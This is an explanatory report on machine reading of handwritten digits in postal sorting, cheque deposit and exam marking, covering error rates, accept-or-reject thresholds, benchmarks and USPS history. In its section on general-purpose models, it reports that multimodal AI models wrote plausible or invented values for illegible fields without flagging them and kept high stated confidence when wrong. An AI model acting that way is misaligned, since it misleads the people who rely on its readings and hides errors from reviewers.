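# Handwritten digit recognition in mail sorting, exam marking and cheque deposit, and the threat of misreading

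## How does a machine read a handwritten number, and how often is it wrong?

In handwritten digit recognition, a computer converts numerals handwritten on paper into numbers that other software can use. Postal operators use it to read postal codes on envelopes and sort the letters. Schools and exam bodies use it to capture numbers from exam papers, and researchers have recently tested it for marking. In *Seeing the Big Picture* (2025), the best AI model graded 288 handwritten arithmetic answers by Ghanaian middle-school students with 95% accuracy. Banks use it to read the amounts on cheques, including cheques that customers deposit by photographing them with a phone (mobile deposit).

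A reading machine can fail in two ways. In a reject, it gives no answer and passes the image to another reader or to a person, which takes time and wages. In a misread, it accepts a number that differs from the one on the paper. A misread is worse because nobody is alerted, so the letter is sent, the mark recorded or the payment made using the wrong number. Much of the design work on these systems goes into turning misreads into rejects at a price the operator will pay.

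### From ink to digits

First, a scanner in a sorting line or bank, or a phone camera in mobile deposit, captures an image of the number. The resolution is modest. The cheque amounts used in *A Comprehensive Comparison of End-to-End Approaches for Handwritten Digit String Recognition* (Hochuli, Britto and colleagues, 2020), for example, were scanned at 200 dots per inch, which makes a digit four millimetres tall only about thirty pixels high.

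Many systems then turn the grey or colour image into pure black and white, a step called binarisation. In its simplest form, the software compares each pixel's brightness with a cut-off and treats darker pixels as ink and lighter ones as paper. This removes shadows and shrinks the data, but it can also erase a pale stroke, leaving a gap in the loop of a 9, or keep a printed background pattern as ink.

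Next the software has to find the number among everything else on the page. This is hard on cheques, which have patterned backgrounds, currency signs, dots, commas and the dashes people draw to stop anyone adding a digit. In *An End-to-End Approach for Recognition of Modern and Historical Handwritten Numeral Strings* (2020), this clutter prevented a conventional preprocessing program from picking out the connected patches of ink it was supposed to treat as digits.

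The classical method then has three stages, which *Reading Courtesy Amounts on Handwritten Paper Checks* sets out. The software cuts the string into single characters, converts each character to a standard form, and classifies it with a neural network. Cutting is the hard part because digits touch, overlap, break into pieces or include part of a neighbour's stroke, and it is difficult to know where a digit ends before knowing which digit it is. The software therefore usually makes more cuts than it needs, classifies the fragments and their combinations, and keeps the combination with the best overall score. Hochuli and colleagues compared cutting methods on 79,464 pairs of touching digits. Programs that made a single cut separated between 59% and 88% of the pairs correctly. The best program that tried many cuts reached 93.8%, but it needed about 45 cuts per pair.

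Newer systems read the whole string without first cutting it into digits. Hochuli and colleagues took Yolo, an existing network for finding objects in photographs, and trained it to treat each digit as an object, so it finds the digits' positions and values in one pass over the image. It correctly read 96.5% of the touching pairs, 97% of 11,585 real strings of two to six digits, 96% of real cheque amounts, and 84% of a collection with more varied handwriting, mostly by students in Vienna.

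A mistake particular to whole-string reading is getting the number of digits wrong. Yolo read 331 as 33, and 5438 as 54138. On a cheque, an error like that changes the amount by a factor of about ten. Misreading a single digit can also be expensive. In *An End-to-End Approach for Recognition of Modern and Historical Handwritten Numeral Strings*, the same type of network read a real cheque amount of 7630500 as 7030500, a difference of 600,000.

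Most current systems classify each digit with a convolutional neural network (CNN). Its first layers apply small filters that respond to edges and strokes, later layers respond to combinations of these, and the last layer produces ten values, one for each digit from 0 to 9. The software rescales these values so that they are positive and add up to one, then chooses the digit with the largest value and uses that value as the confidence score. To score a number with several digits, the software commonly multiplies the scores of its digits. Five digits at 0.99 each give 0.95, so a long number tends to score lower than a short one even when every digit is equally clear.

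### Accept or reject

The machine accepts its reading if the confidence score is at or above a threshold, and otherwise rejects the image. The table shows the results for eight envelopes at two possible thresholds. All the scores are invented.

| Code on the envelope | Machine's reading | Score | Threshold 0.60 | Threshold 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27892 | 27892 | 0.99 | accepted, right | accepted, right |
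| 60614 | 60614 | 0.97 | accepted, right | accepted, right |
| 94110 | 94710 | 0.94 | **misread** | **misread** |
| 33139 | 33139 | 0.91 | accepted, right | accepted, right |
| 48201 | 48201 | 0.83 | accepted, right | reject |
| 75204 | 75209 | 0.78 | **misread** | reject |
| 02138 | 02138 | 0.66 | accepted, right | reject |
| 55401 | 55461 | 0.41 | reject | reject |

At a threshold of 0.60, the machine accepts seven of the eight envelopes and misreads two of those seven. The share it accepts, called the read rate, is 88%. Raising the threshold to 0.90 removes one misread but cuts the read rate to 50%. Two of the four rejected codes had been read correctly, and somebody now has to type them in. Removing the last misread would require a threshold above 0.94, where the machine accepts only two envelopes. You therefore can't tell from a high read rate alone how many of the accepted codes are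 correct.

The best threshold depends on the cost of a misread, *M*, and the cost of a reject, *R*. If a reading has probability *p* of being right, accepting it costs (1 − *p*) × *M* on average and rejecting it costs *R*, so accepting costs no more than rejecting when *p* is at least 1 − *R*/*M*. If having a person type the number costs 5 cents and a misread costs $5, the threshold should be 0.99. This rule only works if the score is calibrated, meaning that readings with a score of 0.99 are right 99 times in 100. Neural networks don't guarantee this, and they can give a wrong answer a high score, especially if somebody has deliberately altered the image so that a machine misreads it but a person does not (an adversarial example).

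For this reason, a well-designed system also cross-checks the number against a second source. On a cheque, the amount in figures (the courtesy amount) should match the amount in words (the legal amount). On an exam paper, the second source can be the class list. The code on the third envelope in the table, 94710, belongs to Berkeley, so if the address line reads San Francisco, the machine can reject the code even though it comfortably passed the threshold. A person reads whatever fails. In the post, this is often someone at a screen far from the sorting machine, who types in the address from an image (remote encoding).

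### Why 99.87% on single digits is not enough

The best-known accuracy figure in this field comes from a collection of handwritten digits that began with the United States census. In the late 1980s, the Census Bureau asked the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) for a way to compare machines that might read its forms. According to *Realistic Handwritten Multi-Digit Writer (MDW) Number Recognition Challenges* (Wagstaff, 2026), thousands of the Bureau's field staff and 500 high-school students in Maryland filled in forms that each held 130 digits, thirteen of each from 0 to 9. When 26 organisations tested 46 classifiers on these digits, the students' digits were much harder to classify than the staff's, though NIST had also used different methods to cut the two groups' digits out of the forms.

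In 1998 Yann LeCun and colleagues mixed the two groups into a new collection, MNIST (for "modified NIST"). It has 60,000 digits for training and 10,000 for testing, each shrunk to 28 by 28 pixels, and no writer appears in both parts. MNIST became the standard exercise in machine learning. Wagstaff cites a record from 2021 of 99.87% accuracy, or 13 mistakes in 10,000 digits.

That is close to perfect for a single digit that somebody else has already found, cut out and centred. A postal code has five of them. Let *e* be the chance that the classifier gets one digit wrong. It gets that digit right with probability 1 − *e*, and if mistakes on different digits are independent, it gets all five right with probability (1 − *e*)⁵. The chance of at least one mistake is therefore

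1 − (1 − *e*)⁵,

which for small *e* is a little under five times *e*. At the record rate, *e* is 0.13% and the five-digit error is 0.65%, or one number in about 154. For a good but ordinary network with an *e* of 0.83%, the sum is 1 − 0.9917⁵, or about 4.1%: one number in 25.

The formula fits fairly well for numbers that people wrote as whole strings. In the tests by Hochuli and colleagues, Yolo's success rate fell from 98.6% on two-digit numbers to 95.8% on six-digit ones. Applying the formula in reverse at each length gives an error per digit of between 0.70% and 0.81%, so nearly all of the decline comes from longer numbers having more digits to misread.

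### Wagstaff's multi-digit benchmark

Wagstaff created a set of test numbers that resemble those a post office or bank receives, first posted in December 2025 and revised in April 2026. Researchers had long been able to string MNIST digits together, but each digit came from a different writer because the published collection did not record who wrote what. Chhavi Yadav and Léon Bottou solved this problem in 2019 by matching the MNIST images to their NIST originals. Their collection, QMNIST, has 402,953 digits by 3,579 identified writers.

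To make each of 10,000 test ZIP Codes (US postal codes), Wagstaff drew a code at random from the 37,988 in use, then a writer at random from a group kept apart for testing, and then one of that writer's images of each digit in the code. A second set has 10,000 cheque amounts, from 5 cents to $76,805.81, with digits that follow the Newcomb-Benford law, which describes many naturally occurring collections of numbers. Under this law, about 30% of numbers start with a 1 and fewer than 5% with a 9. A third set has 10,000 times of day.

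Wagstaff tested three standard kinds of model: a random forest, which is a large group of decision trees that vote; a support vector machine (SVM), which learns boundaries between classes of images; and CNNs of three, five and seven layers, the largest patterned on an older image-recognition network named VGG. Wagstaff trained each model on the 60,000 single digits of MNIST, applied it to each digit of a number separately and joined the answers. A number with any wrong digit counts as a strict error. A strict error is invalid if the result cannot be a real ZIP Code or a properly written amount, and valid if it can.

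| Model | Single digit wrong | ZIP Code wrong, by the formula | ZIP Code wrong, observed | ZIP Code wrong and nonexistent | Cheque amount wrong | Cheque amount wrong and impossible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest, 200 trees | 2.89% | 13.6% | 10.13% | 5.00% | 10.71% | 0.17% |
| SVM | 2.07% | 9.9% | 7.00% | 3.32% | 7.86% | 0.12% |
| CNN, 3 layers | 1.40% | 6.8% | 4.36% | 1.97% | 4.99% | 0.10% |
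| CNN, 5 layers | 1.27% | 6.2% | 4.15% | 2.02% | 4.60% | 0.04% |
| VGG-like CNN, 7 layers | 0.83% | 4.1% | 2.99% | 1.48% | 3.32% | 0.06% |

Every model misreads fewer ZIP Codes than the formula predicts. The best one misreads 2.99%, against a predicted 4.1%. Wagstaff attributes this to the mix of digits, because 8 and 9 are rare in ZIP Codes and classifiers misread some digits more often than others. Two other causes seem likely. Half of the MNIST test digits come from the students with the difficult handwriting, while students make up at most 500 of the roughly 1,800 people who wrote the ZIP Codes. Mistakes also probably cluster in the codes of people who write badly, so more codes are free of mistakes than if mistakes were independent.

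For misreads, the gap between the ZIP Code and cheque columns matters more. About half of the best model's wrong ZIP Codes do not exist, so checking them against the official list turns them into rejects. The other wrong codes, 1.51% of all codes read, do exist. The same network, on digits from the same pool of writers, gets 332 of 10,000 cheque amounts wrong, and 326 of those are valid amounts. The only detectable sign of a wrong amount in this test is a leading zero, as in $047.22. Clock times fall in between, with 2.29% wrong and about a third of the wrong ones impossible. More misreads can be caught when changing one digit usually makes a number invalid, but a sum of money nearly always remains valid.

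Wagstaff also added up the errors in dollars. Over the 10,000 cheques, the SVM's errors, ignoring their direction, totalled $434,309.73, or about $550 per misread cheque. Its largest single error was exactly $70,000, which can only be one digit wrong by seven in the ten-thousands place, such as a 1 read as an 8. The best random forest had a higher total, $549,518.51. The five-layer CNN had the lowest total, average and maximum cost of all the models, even though it misread more cheques than the seven-layer one, so a bank choosing between those two by error rate would have picked the more expensive model.

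All the models overestimated more than they underestimated. After underestimates were subtracted from overestimates, the SVM's average error was $27.67 too much per cheque. Together with the total error, this implies that overestimates made up more than four-fifths of the SVM's error in dollars. The Newcomb-Benford law probably explains much of this, because many amounts start with a 1, and the only smaller digit a 1 can be mistaken for is 0. None of the tested models used this law, and Wagstaff expects that models with it built in could avoid many of the costliest errors.

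Error rates also varied by region. All the ZIP Codes in a sector share their first two digits, so a model that is weak on one of those digits is more likely to misread every ZIP Code there. The SVM's error rate ranged from 1% in one Massachusetts sector to 13% in Puerto Rico. The VGG-like network's ranged from zero in Vermont to 8% in Los Angeles. Although the network was far better on average, its error rate was five percentage points higher than the SVM's in the sector around Wyoming. Wagstaff suggests that a postal service might use different models in different places. These regional differences call for some caution, because ten thousand codes spread over roughly a hundred sectors gives about a hundred per sector, so a five-point difference is about five envelopes.

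These percentages are only a rough guide to how a working system would perform. The benchmark skips the most troublesome step, finding and separating the digits, and its digits come from different places on a form, so they don't touch or overlap as they can in a number written in one go. The writers were Census employees and Maryland teenagers of around 1990, who Wagstaff concedes may not represent the wider population. All of this makes the task easier than reading real mail. On the other hand, the classifiers are simple ones that read each digit alone, and they have no rejection threshold, so every error counts as a misread, whereas a deployed system would reject some of them. The Yolo network of Hochuli and colleagues, which had to find the digits itself, got 3.5% of real five-digit strings wrong. It is therefore fair to expect an error rate of a few per cent from a decent specialised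 reader on tidy forms, before any threshold or cross-check. Untidy writing can raise that rate sharply, as in the Vienna collection, where one string in six was wrong.

### General-purpose models

Many organisations now use a multimodal model for the whole task. This is a general-purpose AI model that takes images as well as text, like those behind current chatbots. *From Handwriting to Structured Data* (Pather, Fouché and colleagues, 2026) describes how such a model works. It divides the picture into a grid of small patches, converts each patch into a list of numbers, and then generates the answer piece by piece, basing each piece on the image and the text so far. It has no separate stage for isolating digits and does not choose among ten options for each one. Its knowledge of language helps it read an unclear word, because usually few other words would fit the sentence. The surrounding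 digits in a number give it much less help with an unclear digit.

The older multimodal models were surprisingly poor at reading isolated digits. *MYOPIA* (Mesabah, Elmansoury and colleagues, 2026) tested three of them on 1,000 MNIST digits. Qwen-VL Max got 94.4% right, GPT-4o 91.5% and the much smaller LLaMA-3.2 11B 59.3%. By the five-digit formula, GPT-4o would make an error in 36% of ZIP Codes, twelve times the rate of Wagstaff's small seven-layer network. Such results go out of date quickly, however. *A Visual Information Extraction System Using Multimodal Large Language Models* (Hsu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-4.1-mini extracted 80.2% of the hand-marked answers on questionnaires about attention disorders, while GPT-5.4-mini extracted 97.5% without a worked example.

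Choi, George and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on cheques in *Cross-Lingual Reusability of LLM Pipelines*. They asked for both amounts on 124 handwritten cheques and counted a cheque as right only if both were exact. GPT-5.1 read 49.2% of the cheques correctly, Claude Opus 4.6 83.9% and Gemini 3.5 Flash 96.0%. The best model's 4% failure rate is not directly comparable with Wagstaff's 3.32%, because the task includes the amount in words and the researchers kept only cheques on which the two amounts differ, so that a model could not copy one from the other. The gap between models is large for products that a buyer might think interchangeable. Claude Opus 4.6 also scored seven points lower when the same request about the same English cheques was written in Korean.

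Machines read messier forms less accurately. Pather and colleagues tested 17 models on South African maternity records, where busy staff write dates sideways and squeeze notes between the boxes. The best models reached about 85% on fields with a fixed set of answers.

The errors also become more dangerous, with misreads where an older system might have produced a reject. When a model in the study by Pather and colleagues could not interpret a field, it left a blank, wrote the closest plausible value or made something up, without flagging the problem. *WildHandBench* (2026), a test of handwriting in general, found that the errors of the stronger models are disproportionately confident, plausible alternatives to what is on the page. In *OmniHandwritingOCR* (2026), several models "corrected" writing in ways that nothing in the image supported. Asking the model how sure it is offers little help.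 Choi, Paul and Singh (2026) found in *CARLAR Influence* that, with cheques, the stated confidence can stay high when the amount is wrong.

One way to restore the option of rejecting a page is to have two models read it and compare their answers. Hsu and colleagues did this for a Texas health organisation, using GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5.4-mini to read the scores that clinicians write on memory-test forms. If the models agree on the type of form and every score, the system accepts the result; otherwise a person decides. The models agreed on 63.8% of 475 test pages (the system's read rate), and 97.5% of the scores on those pages were correct. The best single model got 88.0% of scores right across all the pages.

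Some of that improvement comes from selection, because the pages on which two models agree are mostly the easy ones. On the Mini-Mental State Examination, a standard memory test, GPT-5.4-mini alone already read the forms with 97.5% accuracy. The second model raised accuracy to only 98.5% on the pages where the two agreed, and three pages in ten went to a person for review. The researchers estimated that 10,000 forms would cost $1,480 to enter by hand, $722 with the two models and human review, and $122 with one model and no review.

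Hsu and colleagues also reviewed the 260 fields that GPT-5.4-mini got wrong on the memory tests. Ambiguous drawings of clock faces, which are part of one test, accounted for 81. The model misread a number in 90 cases and reported a number that was not on the page in 36. Illegible handwriting explained only 13, so a person could have read most of the misread digits. On the pages where the two models agreed, 2.5% of scores remain wrong because both models gave the same wrong answer, and no person checks those scores.

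## How does the post read a handwritten address, and what follows from a misread?

A letter dropped into an American street collection box goes by truck to a regional processing plant. There a machine turns each envelope the same way up, prints the postmark and photographs the front. Software finds the address in the photograph, reads it and looks it up in a national address database. If the lookup succeeds, a printer adds a barcode to the envelope, and every later machine sorts the letter by that barcode alone.

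The United States Postal Service (USPS) began working this way in 1982. As *Distribution Technology in the Postal Service* (2003) describes it, an expensive machine reads each letter once, and cheaper barcode sorters handle it at every later stage. Two people can run a barcode sorter at up to 34,650 letters an hour. The machine it replaced sorted about 30,000 an hour and needed 17 people, who read the ZIP Codes and keyed them in.

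The drawback is that an early misread stays with the letter. Suppose the software reads 94110, in San Francisco, as 94710, in Berkeley. The barcode then contains 94710 and no record of how doubtful the reading was. In POSTNET, the barcode format the Postal Service used in the first decades, five bars represent each digit, and exactly two of them are tall. If a smudge makes a short bar look tall, the sorter counts three and can reject the barcode. This check helps protect the number as it passes between machines, but a misread ZIP Code still produces a valid barcode. Anyone who spots the mistake later has to cover the barcode or cross it out, or the next machine will send the letter to Berkeley again.

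A full barcode holds 11 digits: the five-digit ZIP Code, four more that narrow it down to a stretch of one carrier's route, and the last two digits of the house number. Machines can use these to put a carrier's letters in delivery order. *Delivering for America* (2025), from the Postal Service's auditor, the Office of Inspector General (OIG), found that machines ordered 92.5% of letters this way in the 2023 and 2024 financial years; postal managers dispute that figure and put the share at about 94%. When the software accepts a handwritten address, the carrier may therefore be the first person to read it after the letter is posted.

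### How the parts of an address check one another

The software first has to decide which writing on the envelope is the destination address. If it picks the return address instead, it can read every digit correctly and still send the letter back to the sender.

The ZIP Code and the house number consist only of digits, so they are easier to read than a street name in joined-up writing. Researchers at the State University of New York at Buffalo found a way to use these numbers to help read the street name. Only some of the streets in a given ZIP Code have a house with a given number, so once the software has read both numbers, it can get a short list of streets from the database and work out which name best fits the handwriting. If none fits, the software has probably misread one of the numbers, and it can reject the address.

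Checking the ZIP Code against the town and state can also catch many misreads that produce a valid code for somewhere else. This works best for errors in the early digits, which stand for large regions. A mistake in the last digit often gives the code for another part of the same city, so the town still matches and only the street can reveal the error.

Nothing else on the envelope repeats the house number, so if the software reads 114 Main Street as 174 and both houses exist, no check catches the error. This does less harm than a wrong ZIP Code, because the letter is sent only a few doors away and the carrier may well know the name on it.

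### From 2% of handwritten addresses to 98%

Machines could read the digits years before they could read the rest of the address. LeCun, Boser and colleagues (1989), in *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network*, trained an early convolutional network on digits from handwritten ZIP Codes on mail passing through the Buffalo post office. It rejected about 9% of the digits and misread 1% of those it accepted. If the digits are independent and one rejected digit means rejecting the whole five-digit code, the network would accept about 62% of codes and misread 4.9% of those. A sorting plant also needed software to find the digits on the envelope and interpret the street address.

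Brian Tanton, a manager at Lockheed Martin, the Postal Service's main contractor for address readers, writes in Mailing Systems Technology that the company's system read 2% of handwritten addresses in 1995. Lockheed Martin formed a partnership with the Buffalo researchers in 1996, tested the new software at 20 sites late that year and installed it nationally during 1997, and the rate soon reached 23%. Parascript, a company specialising in handwriting, then joined the team, and by 1998 the rate was 52%. At first, a letter that the sorter couldn't read sat in a tray for about half an hour while the software worked on its image, then went through a sorter again. Later versions took less than a fifth of a second per address, fast enough to give an answer during the first pass.

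Mayer, in *Postal Service's upgrades of electronic mail readers exceed target goals*, reported in 1999 that machines were sorting 53% of hand-addressed mail and that the Postal Service wanted 80% by 2001. The Postal Service gave Lockheed Martin a contract worth up to $153.8 million, with incentives for read rates above 75% and for fewer errors. According to the Postal Service, the upgrade raised the rate to 75%. By 2003 it was about 80%.

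USPS's current read rate for handwritten addresses is "nearly 98 percent", against 99.5% for printed ones, according to its *Postal Facts* for 2024. The 99% that postal officials often quote covers all addresses. USPS gave the same figure for handwriting in 2020, so it may not have measured the rate again. The read rate also doesn't measure how accurately the addresses were read.

### The people who type in the rest

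When the software rejects an address, the machine prints an identifying tag on the back of the envelope and sends the picture to a remote encoding centre. A worker there, called a keyer, types in the missing parts. The plant uses the tag to match the keyer's entry to the letter, then prints the barcode.

The Postal Record (2022), the magazine of the letter carriers' union, reports that keyers work in silence, have to process an address every 4.1 seconds, and take a test of speed and accuracy twice a week. Besides bad handwriting, they deal with mail from people abroad who put the lines in an unfamiliar order and from children who address envelopes to "Grandma". One sender wrote only a ZIP Code and a description of a yellow house across from a gas station. The keyer sent it to the local post office, hoping somebody there would recognise the house.

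At the system's peak, 32,000 people processed 24 billion images a year. Only the first of its 55 centres, in Salt Lake City, is still open. It had just over 730 employees in 2024, according to USPS Link's *The Postal Service's digital detectives are marking a milestone*. In The Salt Lake Tribune's *The first and last of its kind* (2016), the centre's manager called it "a single point of failure" whose loss would affect the whole country. The newest count is from 2025, when the operations manager put the past year's total at about one billion pieces, according to The Sun's *Inside secretive USPS facility where workers sit in silence*. There seems to be no public figure for 2026.

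| Year | Images sent for typing | Centres | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 19 billion | 55 | The Salt Lake Tribune |
| 2003 | 6 billion | 20 | *Distribution Technology in the Postal Service* |
| 2015 | 2 billion | 1 | The Salt Lake Tribune |
| 2021 | 1.7 billion (4.7 million a day) | 1 | The Postal Record |
| 2022 | 1.1 billion (3 million a day) | 1 | The Postal Record |
| 2024 | 0.8 billion (2.3 million a day) | 1 | USPS Link |
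| 2025 | about 1 billion | 1 | The Sun |

The yearly totals for 2021 to 2024 are the daily figures multiplied by 365. The 2025 figure is a round number from an interview, so it is weak evidence that the volume has started to rise again.

Very little mail now needs a keyer. The Postal Service handled 371.3 million pieces a day in 2024, according to USPS's *Introduction to Postal Facts*, so the centre received about one piece in 160. The proportion can be higher at a single plant. In July 2025 a manager at the Salt Lake City sorting plant said that 75,000 of its three million letters a day, or 2.5%, had addresses too hard for its machines to read, as reported in CBS News' *When the USPS can't decipher bad handwriting*.

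Better software explains part of the decline, but people also write fewer letters. The best available guide to the number of hand-addressed letters is the volume of single-piece First-Class Mail, the letters that customers post one at a time. Postal managers told USPS OIG that this volume had fallen by 80% since the late 1990s. It is only a rough guide because some of those letters have printed addresses.

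Britain's Royal Mail and Australia Post also received adapted versions of Buffalo's software. Canada Post sent representatives to see how remote encoding worked but, according to the Salt Lake City manager, decided to require customers to print their addresses instead.

### How often is an accepted address wrong?

The publicly available figures are old. Shridhar and Kimura (1995) built a system to work out the nine-digit ZIP Code of hand-addressed mail. It accepted 40.14% of street lines with an error rate of 1.45%. When they drew the possible street names from the national database, it accepted 40.71% and the error rate rose to 1.62%. A database therefore doesn't guarantee fewer misreads, perhaps because a longer list contains more wrong names that the handwriting can resemble.

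USPS's *Letter Recognition Enhancement Program Decision Analysis Request* (2001) gives the nearest official figure, a target error rate below 2%. It also proposed raising the share of letters that machines could process without human help from 85.2% to 93.2%. The plan included money to reward the contractor for cutting errors by up to half, which suggests the error rate was then under 4%. These figures cover printed and handwritten addresses together, and results for handwriting alone were presumably worse. USPS reported that by 2004 the read rate for all letters had passed 90% and the error rate had fallen by 1 percent.

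USPS OIG's *Misrouted Mail Within the U.S. Postal Service Network* (2021) is the best source on what happens to letters in practice. Between March and September 2020, the Postal Service sent 72.5 million of its 47.9 billion First-Class letters to the wrong facility, which is 0.15%, or about 340,000 letters a day. The auditors looked at 21 plants and blamed ordinary handling faults. Workers left old labels on reused trays and sacks, and they let full bins overflow, so mail bounced into the next bin. The pandemic had left the plants short of staff, which may have raised the rate above its usual level.

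An error rate of nearly 2% is compatible with a misrouting rate of 0.15%. Most letters come from businesses, many of which print the barcode themselves, so the address reader cannot misread them. A letter for number 114 that goes to number 174 has still reached the right facility, so the audit does not count it. But many of the 72.5 million letters probably had good barcodes and were in the wrong tray. The audit therefore measures how much mail goes astray for any reason, and is only a loose guide to how often machines misread handwriting.

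The Postal Service's costs help to explain why it can tolerate a misread rate of a per cent or two. In 2001 it assumed that an hour of a keyer's work cost $18.73 and covered 605 images, so a reject cost about 3.1 cents (*R*). Misrouted letters and packages cost it almost $110 million over the seven months of the 2020 audit. Even if letters had accounted for all of that, each misrouted letter would have cost only $1.52 (*M*). The rule 1 − *R*/*M* then gives a threshold of 98%. The true threshold would be lower, because packages accounted for some of the money and keyers' wages have risen since 2001. An operator that counts only its own handling costs, and not the effect of a late letter on the person waiting for it, can therefore reasonably accept an address with a one-in-fifty chance of being wrong.

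The delay is usually a matter of days. USPS OIG traced two parcels bound for Colorado in January 2025. One, from California, went to Florida first and arrived three days late. The other reached Denver, but the Postal Service then sent it to Utah, and it arrived a week late. The auditors warn that the two cases are not representative, and parcels follow different routes from letters, but the cases give an idea of how much a long detour can delay mail.

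### Who could gain from a misread?

No one is known to have made a postal machine misread an address on purpose. Cases could have gone unnoticed, because the auditors were looking for handling faults and a deliberate misread would look just like bad handwriting. The records would also make one hard to trace. When the plant in Madison, Wisconsin, passed mail to other plants and they misrouted it, the tracking system recorded the errors as Madison's. Still, a lack of motive seems a better explanation than a lack of detection, since a sender can already send a letter anywhere in the country by writing the address.

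Somebody else, such as a relative or colleague who finds a letter waiting for the post, might want to divert it. They would have to alter the envelope before it reaches the plant. Sending it to a chosen address would be difficult, because the altered ZIP Code, town, street and house number would all have to point to that address and still look right to a person. Most failed attempts would end with a keyer, who would read the address correctly. Keeping the letter would be far easier. Thieves who want other people's mail also have better methods. WTKR's *USPS inspector general audit finds delayed mail, missing arrow keys, scanning issues* describes an audit in Virginia that found poor control over keys that can open mailboxes across an entire ZIP Code.

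The advantage of a misread to a tamperer is concealment, since the letter appears to have gone astray by accident. The likely result is a few days' delay or a return to the sender. The letter could also reach a stranger, who might open it or hand it back, but the tamperer has little control over who that is. The carrier can still read the correct address on the envelope, but may not check every letter in a thick bundle already in delivery order.

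The recipient might also notice that a letter is missing. The Postal Service's Informed Delivery service emails pictures of incoming envelopes to customers who sign up. More than one in ten eligible households use it, according to KSBY's *Why San Luis Obispo mail takes a detour through Santa Barbara*. The service works well when a letter has the right barcode and then gets lost, but it probably helps less after a misread, because the system would match the picture to the wrong address.

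Delaying mail in bulk would be much harder and more expensive. An attacker would need access to thousands of other people's letters to alter them, and business mail with printed barcodes would be unaffected. The attacker could instead post letters that the machines would reject, to overload the keyers in Salt Lake City. Increasing the centre's 2024 workload by a tenth would take 230,000 letters a day, which would cost almost $190,000 a day at the current 82 cents a stamp. The centre could probably absorb the extra work, since it handled twice its 2024 volume in 2021. The harm would also be hard to distinguish from normal service. In the 2024 financial year, 13.5% of First-Class Mail was late, and auditors found 1.5 million delayed pieces at just 62 facilities, for reasons such as poor supervision and staff shortages.

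Ballots are a more worrying target because a short delay can keep a vote from being counted. The allowed delay varies by state. California counts a ballot postmarked by Election Day if it arrives within seven days, according to KEYT's *U.S. Postal Service shifts postmarking process from local post offices* (2025). A misread address doesn't change the postmark, so a ballot that takes a detour of a few days still counts. Utah requires ballots to be in officials' hands on election night, according to FOX 13 News' *USPS changes postmark rules* (2025), so the same detour could disqualify a ballot there.

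Even so, the attacker would need to get hold of ballots from many voters, and anyone who had them could destroy them instead. Election offices also normally print their address on the return envelope, so there is no handwriting for the machine to misread. Individual barcodes would make it easier to notice ballots that stop moving. In an audit of the 2024 election, the OIG recommended more incentives for printing them, and the Postal Service agreed, according to USPS OIG's *Open Audit Recommendations*. The Postal Service rejected a second recommendation, to scan ballots that local offices handle without sending them to a plant, but those ballots never pass through an address reader.

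For mailed ballots, ordinary postal delays are a bigger risk than a misread address. Every voter in San Luis Obispo County, California, lives more than 50 miles from the processing hub, and officials there warn that a ballot may not be postmarked on the day the voter posts it. They advise posting it at least a week before the election.

Tax returns have some of the same protection as Californian ballots. US tax law treats the postmark date as the filing date, so a return posted on time but misrouted by a machine should not incur the late-filing penalty of 5% of the tax due for each month, up to 25%. The return does have to arrive eventually, and a sender without proof of posting may have trouble if it never does.

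Legal notices are the one case where the sender could benefit from a misread address. A landlord or creditor might have to post a notice but prefer that it never arrived. If a machine misread the address, the sender could point to an envelope that any person would read correctly. But the notice would probably still arrive a few days late, and a sender that dishonest could claim to have posted a notice without doing so. People can send important notices by Certified or Registered Mail, which comes with a receipt and tracking information, according to FOX 13 Seattle's *USPS policy change means WA ballots may need manual postmark stamp*. The tracking record would help show that the notice went to the wrong place.

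## Where do exams depend on machine-read handwriting, and what could a misread change?

Software can read four kinds of handwriting on an exam paper: the student's number, the marks an examiner has written, short answers and whole worked solutions. Universities routinely use it to read student numbers. Software that adds up handwritten marks is still at the research stage, and some exam boards no longer need it because their examiners enter marks on a computer. Systems for reading short exam answers are mostly experimental, although parents and teachers use phone apps to check arithmetic homework. Universities have begun to use AI models to grade worked solutions, usually with an instructor reviewing at least some of the grades.

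A student usually loses a point or two from a misread answer, and a misread mark can change a grade. A misread student number can assign one student's entire exam to another.

### Matching a paper to a student

Plom, an open-source system for marking scanned exams, can print a box for an eight-digit student number on each paper. After scanning, the software looks for the box's bold outline, finds the digits from their known positions inside it and reads them with a trained model. It then matches the result against the class list. Plom's *Identifying papers* describes the matches as "over 95% accurate" in practice. By default, a person has to confirm each one.

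Crowdmark, a commercial marking platform, asks students to write their first name, last name and student ID in separate fields on the cover page. According to Crowdmark's *New feature*, which announced a trial version, the software matches these to the course records in the background and the instructor handles any unmatched papers. The name provides a second check on the number, but a wrong match could go unnoticed if the instructor looks only at the unmatched papers.

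A class list helps because it reduces the possible numbers to a few hundred at most. Suppose that three students take an exam, with these invented numbers:

| Student | Number written | Machine's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Amina | 31204758 | 31209758 |
| Bruno | 31209758 | 31209758 |
| Chen | 31268140 | 31266140 |

Nobody in the class has the number 31266140. It differs from Chen's number by one digit and from everyone else's by five, so the software can safely match that paper to Chen.

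Amina's paper is harder to match because the software has read her 4 as a 9, producing Bruno's number, so two papers seem to belong to Bruno. To separate them, the software can use its scores for the one digit that differs between the two students' numbers. Suppose that digit scored 0.55 as a 9 and 0.44 as a 4 on Amina's paper, and 0.98 as a 9 and 0.01 as a 4 on Bruno's. Matching both papers correctly has a combined score of 0.44 × 0.98, or about 0.43. Swapping them scores 0.55 × 0.01, which is less than 0.01. The software should therefore match the first paper to Amina, even though on its own it looked slightly more like Bruno's.

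If Bruno misses the exam, this correction fails. His number is still on the list, no other paper is a better match for it, and 0.55 is higher than 0.44, so Bruno gets Amina's mark and the records show Amina as absent. Plom's documentation warns that mistakes are more common when the class list includes students who did not write the test. Removing absent students from the list before running the software should prevent many of these mistakes.

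A misread student number will rarely match a classmate's. Suppose 300 students have numbers scattered at random through a block of 10,000, all with the same first four digits. An error in one of the last four digits has about a 3% chance of producing another student's number, and an error in the first four has no chance. But an accuracy of 95% could still mean 15 wrong matches in a class of 300. A person who spends ten seconds on each paper can confirm all 300 in 50 minutes, which seems well worth the time.

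Printing students' names on the papers in advance avoids the need to read handwritten names, but it causes other errors. Plom's developers say they have had students sit in the wrong seat, or cross out the printed name and write their own. They say staff have also scanned an unused paper by accident and given an absent student a zero.

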